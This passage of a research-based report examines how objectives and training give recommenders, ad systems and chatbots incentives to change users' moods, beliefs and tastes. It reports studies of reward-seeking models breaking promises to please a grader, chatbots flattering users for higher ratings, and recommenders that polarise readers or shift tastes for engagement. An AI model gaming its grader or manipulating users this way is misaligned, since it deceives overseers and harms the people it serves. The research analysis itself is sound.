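Unlike Everitt and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would if the system took no action. This includes side effects. A system rewarded only for acting at random would have no control incentive over its users, but its random actions might still change them. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. With γ at 0.5, the news app has a control incentive over the reader's mood,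 but if she would have read the calm article anyway, the app's best policy leaves her mood as it would have been.

Carroll and colleagues use their own definition to prove a theorem about long horizons. It covers finite settings in which every action has a predictable effect and the person has two possible cognitive states. The person starts in the first state. In some situation the system can reach, an available action moves them to the second, and nothing can move them back. If the system can then earn a higher long-run average reward per step than it could without changing the person, every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon changes the person. The theorem doesn't address whether training finds such a policy.

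In the proof, changing the person's state takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. The gain per step afterwards may be tiny, but it adds up until the horizon ends. If the change loses 1,000 points and then yields an extra tenth of a point per step, the system recovers the loss after 10,000 steps.

The theorem gives every step equal weight. Many systems instead multiply the reward by γ once for each step into the future, so distant rewards count for very little. With γ at 0.99, an extra 0.1 points at every later step adds up to only 9.9 points, even over an endless future, which is too little to make up for a loss of 1,000. This discounting can therefore remove an incentive that would exist if all steps over a long horizon counted equally.

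The theorem also assumes that the person cannot change back. Bob's case does not meet this condition, since he recovers when the system stops, though his scores as a believer are high enough to make continuing worthwhile. A reader's mood may last only a few minutes. If a change fades after five steps, it has to add more reward in those steps than the system gave up to cause it, or renewing it has to sacrifice little reward. Extending the horizon to a thousand steps makes no difference. The theorem is therefore more relevant to lasting changes, such as new beliefs and habits, than to moods.

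Longer horizons also allow more kinds of influence. During training, a system cannot carry out a ten-step plan if each episode ends after five steps. For these reasons, some researchers have recommended keeping systems myopic.

Clickbait is the counterexample. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system with a horizon of one does best by always showing clickbait to a user it has not yet disillusioned, while a system with a longer horizon does better by showing honest news. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

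The result also depends on whether the horizon has a fixed end. If the score covers a session of fixed length, the best policy in the clickbait example shows honest news until the last step and then clickbait, because clickbait at that point can't reduce any later reward. A system that always plans the same number of steps ahead never reaches a last step, so with a horizon longer than one step it keeps showing honest news.

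In the news app, the unsettling article was the better choice only at an intermediate horizon, long enough to include the click but not the lost visits. Carroll and colleagues give an example of this with more steps. Influencing the user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on in the steps that follow, while leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. In another of their examples, which is contrived, the better policy keeps switching between odd and even horizons, however long the horizon gets.

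A system can usually influence people in several ways, so changing its horizon may remove one incentive and create another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers extend its horizon to discourage clickbait. The longer horizon then allows the recommender to discover ways to make users addicted.

Developers can also misjudge how long their system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's practice in 2016 of choosing each video by how much it was expected to add to the user's watch time over the whole session. How long a session lasts depends partly on what the system recommends next. If developers keep retraining the predictions on data from the latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system therefore approaches the best policy for the whole session. It does so even though it looks myopic, because it makes one choice at a time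 and does no planning. Predictions are noisy and users change, so real systems may fall well short of that policy.

The current case for longer horizons comes from work on chatbots. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings of individual conversations don't capture harms that build up over repeated use. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI but gradually lost expertise. A specialist who rated each answer by how useful it was that day would have had no reason to rate it poorly.

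A longer horizon helps only if the harm to the user eventually lowers something the developer measures. Denton and colleagues also warn of emotional dependence, and a dependent user may come back more often. Dependence could therefore raise a chatbot's score more if developers counted return visits over a year than if they scored a single conversation. Denton and colleagues want developers to aim for users' long-term well-being, which is much harder to measure than visits.

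### One rating at the end

The timing of a rating matters as well as the horizon. One of the eight objectives Carroll and colleagues compare is final reward, in which the person evaluates everything that happened from the state they are in at the end.

In Bob's example with a horizon of one, he scores the conspiracy theory at −100 if he judges it in the state he is in when the system selects it, but at 100 if he judges it afterwards, as a believer. He scores inaction, which leaves him as he was, at 10. Final reward leaves out his original objection, so a single step is enough to make the conspiracy theory the better choice.

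Ratings of chatbot answers resemble the "likes" discussed earlier, because people read an answer before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues point out that training may therefore reward flattery, an authoritative tone or the hiding of information unless developers take special precautions, even if they treat the whole answer as one action with one reward. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, makes the related argument that ratings collected within a single session put too much weight on "immediate affect repair", or making the user feel better straight away.

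A better mood can raise a person's ratings of everything. In an example adapted from Carroll and colleagues, a chatbot can give a plain answer or pad it with compliments. In her ordinary mood, the user would give the plain answer 5 points and the padded one 0. The compliments improve her mood so that she rates everything 20 points higher, and she would then give the plain answer 25 and the padded one 20. She prefers the plain answer by 5 points in either mood. But she rates each answer in the mood it leaves her in, so the plain answer gets 5 and the padded one gets 20. A developer who compared these ratings would conclude that users like compliments.

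The same thing happens over a longer conversation if she rates each answer in the mood she was in just before it. The first padded answer scores 0 and each later one scores 20, while plain answers throughout score 5 each. The highest-scoring policy pads every answer except the last, which it gives plainly for a score of 25. If she read both kinds of answer before choosing between them, her better mood would probably help both equally, and she would choose the plain one.

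### Influence that people want

One objection is that almost everything useful an AI system does for people changes their state, as in the earlier examples of teaching and therapy. If rewarding such changes is a fault in an objective, developers could not build a tutor that aims to teach.

Carroll and colleagues show the difficulty with a second example that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. She does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, and scores a nudge at −100. The nudge energises her, and she then scores further nudges at 100. Over three steps, real-time reward favours nudging Diana for the same reason it favours turning Bob into a believer. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happens to Bob, but no rule based only on the numbers can separate the two cases. Even Diana's case is debatable,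 since she may be entitled to spend the evening resting.

Even if a single reward function treats Diana's mood as one more fact about the world, whoever writes it still has to decide whether the tired or the energised Diana should judge the nudge.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the objection further in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people form many of their preferences through dealing with tools, institutions and one another, so a system that interacts with people cannot avoid affecting those preferences. Even asking about a preference can affect it. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the two figures are equivalent. People also accept some deliberate shaping of preferences, as when schools try to teach tolerance and fairness or public health campaigns try to make people want to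 stop smoking.

Kanwal and Tran therefore propose judging a system by how it changes people's preferences as well as whether it satisfies them. Their criteria include whether the person would endorse the change on reflection, whether it has a sound basis in knowledge, and whether there are limits on manipulation. These criteria give some grounds for treating Bob and Diana differently, because Bob's approval as a believer depends on false beliefs, while Diana's depends on how she feels once she is moving. But to apply them, a developer needs information that the reward functions leave out, such as whether the content is true and what the person would say if they knew why the system had chosen it.

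Finding the incentive lets a developer see before training what the score will reward, and decide whether they can defend it to the people affected. When the chatbot compliments the user, the developer does not have to decide which mood's judgment to rely on, because the user prefers the plain answer in both moods.

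## When a learning algorithm discovers that reward

Anyone who knows the numbers can show with one line of arithmetic that the unsettling article earns the news app more when the later click has full weight. A learning algorithm starts without those numbers and has to use records of what readers did to estimate which article does better.

### What the learner needs

The app has to vary its articles, because if it always placed the council budget story above the burglar alarm advertisement, no amount of data would show how readers respond after a different story. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, treats variation as measurable. The model's developers predicted whether reinforcement learning would amplify a misbehaviour from how common it already was and how much more reward than average it earned. A related equation predicts that reward rises faster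 when the model's attempts at the same task differ more in reward. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers found that the equation's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

Training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. An app that picks some articles at random will soon show an unsettling one. A language model can probably make a customer more receptive before anyone rewards it for doing so, because the human writing it learned from includes a great deal of sales talk.

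The data must also connect the article to the later click. If the publisher's editorial and advertising teams kept separate logs and had no shared way to identify readers, neither log would contain the pattern. Even when the data connects the two events, the algorithm has to credit the article for the click. If γ is 0 and the click comes one step later, it should give the article no credit.

Finally, the learner needs enough readers to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose the app randomly assigns readers to the calm or the unsettling article and counts clicks on the same advertisement. A standard approximation for the number of readers needed in each group is

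n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the usual click rate and δ is the difference to be detected. The 16 comes from two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. Together they require a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Since the variance of the difference between two click rates is roughly 2p(1 − p)/n, the multiplier is 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

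If 1% of readers normally click and the unsettling article raises that by 5%, the new rate is 1.05% and δ is 0.0005. The formula gives about 634,000 readers per group, or nearly 1.3 million in total. With 1,000 people in each group, a laboratory could reliably detect only an effect that more than doubled the click rate. A platform with ten million readers a day would have enough data in about three hours.

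Halving the effect quadruples the number of readers needed to detect it. If the best mood depends on the product and the reader, each combination also needs its own sample, so a hundred combinations would take the same platform almost two weeks. Large effects need far fewer readers. About 600 per article would be enough in the invented example, where the click rate rises from 2% to 5%.

These figures indicate scale, but learning can happen below them. An app can favour whichever article is slightly ahead, often be wrong, and correct itself the next day, whereas a researcher who publishes a false result may mislead people for years. The app can also pool what it learns from similar articles and readers.

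A large platform has many readers and usually some variation in what it shows them. Developers have more control over whether the algorithm credits earlier actions for later rewards. They might expect a myopic learner, which optimizes only immediate reward, to ignore any reward that depends on changing the reader first, and Krueger and colleagues tested this.

### Two tests of a myopic learner

They designed two tests in which a learner can do better over time by sacrificing some performance at the present step. A learner passes if it doesn't make the sacrifice.

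In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers, A and B, at every step and is trained to reduce its squared error. Both numbers vary randomly around 0, so 0 is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 at the next step, and so perfectly predictable. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error on B but removes the random variation in A one step later. A recommender would do something similar if it made a poor recommendation today that left its users easier to predict tomorrow.

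The repeated-choice test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner plays against its own previous move, which it cannot observe.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. A learner that always defects settles at −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic learner should defect, so cooperation is the failure in this test. It means the learner has adopted an action that benefits it only by changing the next state.

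With ordinary training, which counted only the present step, learners almost always passed both tests. The incentive was present but hidden.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and tunes them along the way. After a fixed interval, an outer loop compares the learners and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything the best ones have learned. It then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In this experiment, the outer loop scored each learner only on its performance at the last step of the interval.

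The reward had not changed, and each learner still trained myopically, but large populations now often failed both tests. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to make the sacrifice and benefits from it. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner before ordinary training corrects it.

### How the learners got round the short horizon

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the learners it compares. By the end of a ten-step interval, a learner's results depend partly on what it did in the first nine steps. To test this explanation separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a simpler outer loop that used reinforcement learning to raise the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

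However, population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step. The researchers suggest that the outer loop was picking up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raised its present reward.

They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 1/2, and the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. The copy also scores 1/2 at first, because it takes over a game in which the last move was cooperation. The original now scores −1/2, because its last move was defection. One step later, both defectors score −1/2 while the other three learners still score 0, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

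The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and had the learner explore at random a tenth of the time. If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection whatever it did next, defecting would bring an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect.

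But the learner's moves come in runs. Cooperating during a mostly cooperative run usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defecting during a run of defection usually follows defection and earns −1/2. If the learner averages its experience over both runs, cooperating can look as good as defecting or better. An occasional random defection in a cooperative run earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting, until the learner switches. It then collects rewards of −1/2, the estimate falls, and the learner returns to cooperating.

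Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs, which differed only in their random seeds. In the failed runs shown in detail, learners cooperated about 80–90% of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps did not fix the problem. To produce these failures, the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and set its previous move to cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a γ of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but the failure rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary systems fail.

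A news app could make the same mistake if it showed unsettling articles in phases. Readers would still be worried by yesterday's article when they saw today's, and the app would credit today's article with clicks that yesterday's had helped produce.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next built a simple simulation of a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender, a small neural network, trains to predict that click.

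The algorithm's choice of top article also changes the users, who become more interested in that article's topic. This rule is based on evidence that people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. User types that like the top article then visit more often, and those that dislike it visit less. Either change can make clicks easier to predict.

The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, an outer loop that selected learners for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the learners accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one user type usually accounted for nearly all visits.

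More accurate recommenders might cause more change simply because they show people more of what they like, so the researchers compared learners with and without the outer loop at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals. If that holds outside the simulation, a test on a weak early version of a recommender could miss the problem.

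The researchers wrote the rule that recommendations change people into the simulation, so it does not show that real recommenders do this. The outer loop increased the change. The pattern held across different settings only if the user types started out about equally common and visiting habits changed faster than interests.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any sacrifice it makes benefits another learner. In the repeated-choice test, a learner that cooperates then loses half a point while improving the next learner's score, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the one that cooperated.

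Swapping reduced failures in both tests to almost the level of ordinary training and eliminated them in Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten learners swapped at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the news simulation did not work. With population-based training, users' interests and the mix of users changed about as much as they did without swapping. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made the recommenders learn less well. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies' users become more different over time. Once one copy's users mostly read about sport and another's about politics, a recommender moved between them makes the wrong predictions. Real audiences differ from the start, so a publisher that rotated models between countries or age groups would probably have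 the same problem.

### Choosing between versions of a model

Companies can create an outer loop without using population-based training. Suppose a publisher trains ten myopic versions of its article recommender with different data and settings. It tries each on a separate group of readers for a month, keeps the one that brings in the most advertising clicks per reader, and builds the next ten from it. Each version optimizes only for the present step, but the publisher selects for clicks over the whole month. A version that happens to leave readers in a mood to click on advertisements is therefore more likely to be kept.

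This is an inference from the simulations, not a finding about any company. There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect in practice. Krueger and colleagues used up to 1,000 learners and compared them every few steps, while a publisher might compare a few versions a month. Most of the difference in clicks between those versions would also come from things other than mood, such as how well each version matches articles to readers.

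Even weak selection can add up over many rounds. If the versions' clicks follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If clicks have a correlation of only 0.1 with the versions' effect on readers' mood, the winner's effect on mood will on average be about 0.15 standard deviations above the mean. If each new batch varies as much around the last winner, twenty rounds will shift the effect on mood by about three standard deviations.

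Evolutionary biologists do this kind of calculation with the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. In the simplest experiment, the researchers kept the reward the same and varied how closely an unrewarded trait was associated with an action's quality. The trait spread when it tended to accompany good actions and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones. The equation tracked both changes closely. The researchers then tested it on small language models.

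Unsettling articles could spread through a publisher's successive versions in the same way even if worried readers clicked no more than others. For instance, the unsettling articles might happen to be shorter, so more readers would reach the advertisement at the end.

The way the publisher assigns readers also affects which version gets credit for later clicks. If each reader stays with one version for the month, that version gets the later clicks its own articles helped to produce. If the publisher reassigns readers at every visit, all the versions share those clicks, much as in context swapping. The publisher would then learn less about slow harms, such as readers losing trust in the app, because all the versions would share those too.

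*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) considers accuracy as the metric instead of clicks, and describes how a platform can make its predictions look more accurate by pushing people towards what it predicted. In an extreme example, the platform predicts users' mental health risk for a stress-reduction app, and improves its accuracy by worsening the mental health of users it has labelled high-risk. The analysis is theoretical and offers no new evidence that platforms do this.

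### Models that respond to what their grader rewards

If a capable language model can represent the process that scores it, it can work out what that process is likely to reward, so it may not need to discover every rewarded behaviour by trial and error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

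Such a model behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

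The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference more, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little.

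The pattern may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That was a course project on one model family, so it limits how far the o3 result generalises but casts little doubt on the result itself.

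Neither experiment tested whether a model changes a person's state. The graders in the documents were automated code graders, which have no mood. A model can adapt to a grader's preferences without trying to change them, much as in state targeting. For reward-seeking to lead to state shaping, the model would also have to represent that its earlier messages could change the person's mood, and expect a better score from changing it.

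State shaping does not require reward-seeking either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a system takes unintended actions that earn high reward. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, gives the example of a game-playing system that sent its boat spinning for points but had no concept of a reward model. The learners in the repeated-choice test were simpler still. In the version with population-based training, each learner's entire policy was one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting.

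Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, covers both kinds of system by examining why any trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind the increase, and the team tested it on several training set-ups and models. A developer might use it to study why a chatbot had started opening its answers with compliments. The developer would still need to measure how the compliments changed users, and whether that change raised the reward, before calling it state shaping.

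*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model of which traits might spread most easily, predicts that training on more varied tasks favours reward-seeking if reasoning about reward helps on average and that skill carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post describes some of the model's assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.

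If the same logic applies to state shaping, a learner should discover a tactic more easily when it works in many situations. An advertising system may need to put people in a different mood for each product. But compliments that raise a user's ratings would earn a chatbot extra reward on almost any subject, so each conversation would provide more training evidence for the same tactic.

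## Advertising and recommendation systems trained to move users between states

Engineers have built some systems to change what people want. *Learning to Infer User Hidden States for Online Sequential Advertising* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes one for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. It chooses a series of advertisements meant to take a shopper from noticing a product to buying it. In the paper's example, a shopper notices a gaming chair in one part of the app, clicks on it there a little later, and buys it after visiting another part. A system that counted only the immediate response would give the first exposure no credit for the sale.

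### Stages of a purchase on Taobao

The system cannot observe what a shopper intends, so it treats her intention as a hidden state and estimates it from her behaviour. This setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The system keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it at every visit. It first calculates how its last action is likely to have changed her state, then gives more weight to the states that best fit what she did.

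Peng and colleagues estimated the states from the app's records. They chose three states because adding more barely improved the fit, then named each one after its typical behaviour. The table shows how many shoppers started in each state, and how often a typical shopper in that state had already seen or clicked on the advertisement in two sections of the app.

| State | Shoppers starting there | Exposures in "Good Items" | Clicks in "Good Items" | Exposures in "Guess What You Like" |
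|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 73% | 2.22 | 0.06 | about 0 |
| Search | 24% | 3.56 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| Interest | 3% | 8.41 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

At each step, a shopper in the awareness state had on average a 15% chance of moving to search and a 13% chance of moving to interest. Shoppers who reached either of those states nearly always stayed there, and none returned to awareness.

The system acts on these estimates by raising, lowering or leaving alone the score that decides which advertisement appears. Its reward is the advertiser's profit, which is the price of anything the shopper buys minus what the advertiser pays for clicks. The team gave sales five times their normal weight because purchases are much rarer than clicks. They also added 20% to the cost of a click whenever the system had raised an advertisement's score, to keep the system from promoting everything. The system is not rewarded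 directly for moving a shopper to a particular state, but it can earn more reward by doing so because shoppers in the search and interest states bring in more profit.

The team first tested the system offline, using a neural network trained on three days of records from 4,988 users to simulate shoppers' clicks and purchases. With γ, the weight on later rewards, set to 0.1, the system earned 7.9% more reward than manual bidding. A contextual bandit, which optimizes only immediate reward, earned 12.8% more than manual bidding. With γ at 0.9, the system earned 25.2% more, so its advantage over the bandit in this simulation came from giving more weight to later rewards.

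These simulated shoppers may have been too easy to influence. Someone who keeps coming back to look at dresses sees more dress advertisements and is also more likely to buy a dress. A simulator that learns from such records can credit the advertisements with purchases that would have happened anyway.

A live test avoided that problem. It ran for about a week in late 2019 with 9.2 million randomly sampled users and 664 advertisers. The control group saw advertisements chosen by Taobao's existing system, which optimised immediate reward. With almost the same spending, the new system brought advertisers 9.02% more revenue, and Alibaba then put it into regular use.

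The live test is good evidence that the system made advertisers more money, but it does not show that the system changed shoppers' minds. The states have psychological names, but the system infers them partly from how many times a shopper has seen an advertisement. Showing it again can therefore make the system more confident that she is interested, even if her interest has not changed. The count of past exposures can never fall, which may be why no shopper returned to the awareness state. Some of the extra revenue could also have come from recognising shoppers who were already close to buying, which is state targeting. The two systems used different algorithms as well as different horizons, so the difference in revenue cannot be attributed to the horizon alone.

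### Advertisements that work after a delay

*Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (Cheng, Zhao and Xu, 2025) represents a customer's state by the time since she last saw the advertisement and the time between her last two exposures, without psychological labels. If the system wins an auction to show the advertisement again, expected purchases depend on the customer's characteristics and the time since the last exposure. If it loses, the last advertisement's effect continues, multiplied by a factor that changes with time. This factor can be greater than 1, so an advertisement may have its largest effect after a delay.

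An invented example shows how a system could use this. A customer's first advertisement brings in £4 of expected sales when it appears, and another £1 in the next round if nothing replaces it. Repeating it in the next round, when she is tired of it, brings in £3, but repeating it after a gap of one round brings in £6. Each showing costs £1.

Showing the advertisement in all three rounds earns £4 + £3 + £3 − £3 = £7. Showing it only in the first and third rounds earns £4 + £1 + £6 − £2 = £9. A myopic system would show it in the second round, because that earns £2 after costs and waiting earns £1. A system with a longer horizon would hold the advertisement back in the second round because of how the customer will respond later, although nothing in its model represents her mood or beliefs.

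Cheng and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total shortfall from the best possible policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of customers. A fixed strategy's shortfall grows in direct proportion to that number, so the algorithm should eventually do better. In their simulation, which used no real advertising data, this took more than 15,000 customers. At that point, the algorithm's average shortfall was 8,505, compared with 7,142 for a strategy of always buying the advertisement. After 20,000 customers, the algorithm's shortfall was 8,525 and the fixed strategy's was 9,568, though results varied widely between runs. Advertisements in the simulation earned about five times what they cost, so always buying them was already close to the best policy.

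### Leading a user to a chosen film

Recommendation researchers use the term "proactive recommendation" for steering people towards an item they would not currently choose. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) proposes it for companies that want to promote particular products. In the paper's example, a man has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and a service wants him to watch the romance *The Notebook*. Recommending it immediately would probably fail, so the service first recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, which suit his existing tastes, then *Titanic*, which has the same director as those three, and finally *The Notebook*.

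To train such a system, the team cut real viewing histories into shorter sequences and treated the last item in each as the destination. A neural network learned to predict each next item from the earlier items and the destination. It also learned a number for each user, which the team calls impressionability. A high number gives the destination more weight, so the system uses a more direct route for users rated as easy to influence.

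The team tested the network on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm, with destinations chosen at random. Within 20 steps, it reached the destination for 25.9% of users on MovieLens and 14.2% on Last.fm. The best competing methods reached it for 7.3% and 6.25%.

The researchers assumed that users accept every recommendation, and they counted the destination as "reached" whenever the system's own list included it. A system could get a perfect score on this measure by recommending *The Notebook* straight away.

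They therefore also measured whether the path made the user more likely to accept the destination, using a second recommendation model, trained to predict what people choose next, in place of the user. After the path, the destination rose by an average of 805 places in this model's ranking of 3,415 films, and by 161 places among 2,682 music items. But the model was a rough substitute for a person, since the item a user actually chose next was among its top 20 predictions for only 26% of users on MovieLens and 5% on Last.fm.

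More fundamentally, viewing records don't establish whether a film changed anyone's taste. People who watched *Avatar* and then *Titanic* may have liked romances all along. If so, the records only show which films appeal to the same people, and watching *Avatar* would not give Eric a taste for romance. Better prediction would not solve this. The researchers would have to show people films at random and see what they chose afterwards.

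Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, drop the assumption that users accept everything. Their method updates its estimate of the user's tastes after each response and then scores every item:

score = chance of a click × (item's similarity to the target − user's similarity to the target)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user's tastes have a similarity of 0.1 to the target. The target has a similarity of 1, but she has only a 0.1 chance of clicking it, so it scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. An item about halfway there, with a similarity of 0.5 and a click chance of 0.4, scores 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.16. An item just like her current favourites scores 0 however likely she is to click, because it brings her tastes no closer to the target. The method therefore picks the halfway item.

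Bi and colleagues tested this over 20 rounds on about 6,000 simulated users, who could also get bored with an item or a category. The users' similarity to the target rose by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.06 under the earlier network from Zhu and colleagues and almost no change under an ordinary recommender. But users clicked on only 40% of the recommendations from Bi and colleagues' method, compared with 56% of those from the ordinary recommender.

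The result depends heavily on the simulation's rule that a user's tastes move a fifth of the way towards each item she clicks on. The method assumes the same kind of movement when it scores items. The experiment shows that the method can find a good route if people change in this way, but it cannot show whether real people do.

In *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks*, Pan, Bi and colleagues (2024) propose steering a person's interests through her friends. Their system shows the target item to people she trusts so that their interest might spread to her. It balances this influence against the harm to the friends, who may see the item in place of something they would prefer. The researchers tested the system on real datasets with partly simulated responses. If the approach worked on a real platform, a record of what she herself had seen would not contain the actions that changed her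 interests.

In all these proactive systems, someone chose the target in advance. Steering users reduced clicks in the test by Bi and colleagues, which suggests that a system rewarded only for clicks would not steer people this way unless their new tastes later led to enough extra clicks to make up for the loss.

### Rewarding engagement alone

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a case where users' new tastes do bring enough clicks to make up for those lost while changing them. They rewarded the recommender for engagement, defined as how well the item a user picks matches the user's tastes at that moment, and gave it no target tastes to move users toward. The same kind of reward made it worthwhile to turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories.

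The simulation represents each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. At each step, users choose from a list of items, partly at random. Their tastes then shift according to a rule adapted from an economic theory, in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy. A recommender can exploit this by showing a lot of one kind of content, which leads users to expect more of it and shifts their tastes towards it.

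The researchers also made users' choices less random when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it can increase engagement by moving people towards those points.

One study compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement. The long-term recommender concentrated users' tastes in one small region, and the myopic one had a much weaker version of the same effect. The table shows scores for the same choices by three standards. One standard is the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, which is a rough no-action baseline.

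| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | Myopic | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender scored 31% better on the measure it was trained on, but its recommendations had roughly zero value when judged by what users wanted at the start. A company that monitored only engagement would see only the improvement.

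Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-term recommender without access to the simulated users. They trained it on a model of the users' behaviour, which had been learned from 7,500 records of earlier interactions. The recommender still learned to shift users' tastes, and scored −1.24 when judged by their original tastes. If this carries over to real services, a company could end up with a recommender that shifts its users' tastes after training only on old records, without experimenting on any users during training.

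The researchers wrote the rule for how users' tastes change, decided where users would be predictable, and acknowledge choosing a set-up in which reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive to change users. They did not make changing users one of the recommender's goals. The experiment shows that an ordinary objective can produce state shaping when shaping helps meet that objective, but not how often this is the case in real services. The researchers also tested a penalty for unwanted shifts.

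### Polarising readers for later clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a simpler simulation that makes it easier to see what the recommender learned. The recommender offers each simulated reader 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. The five readers range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. At the start, for example, the strongly left-wing reader has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other.

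The readers change only when they see an article from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is based on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

The recommender is given no information about a reader's politics, only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the reader has clicked on. Even so, it learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on those. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It mostly recommended what the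 centrist reader, whom it could not polarise, already liked.

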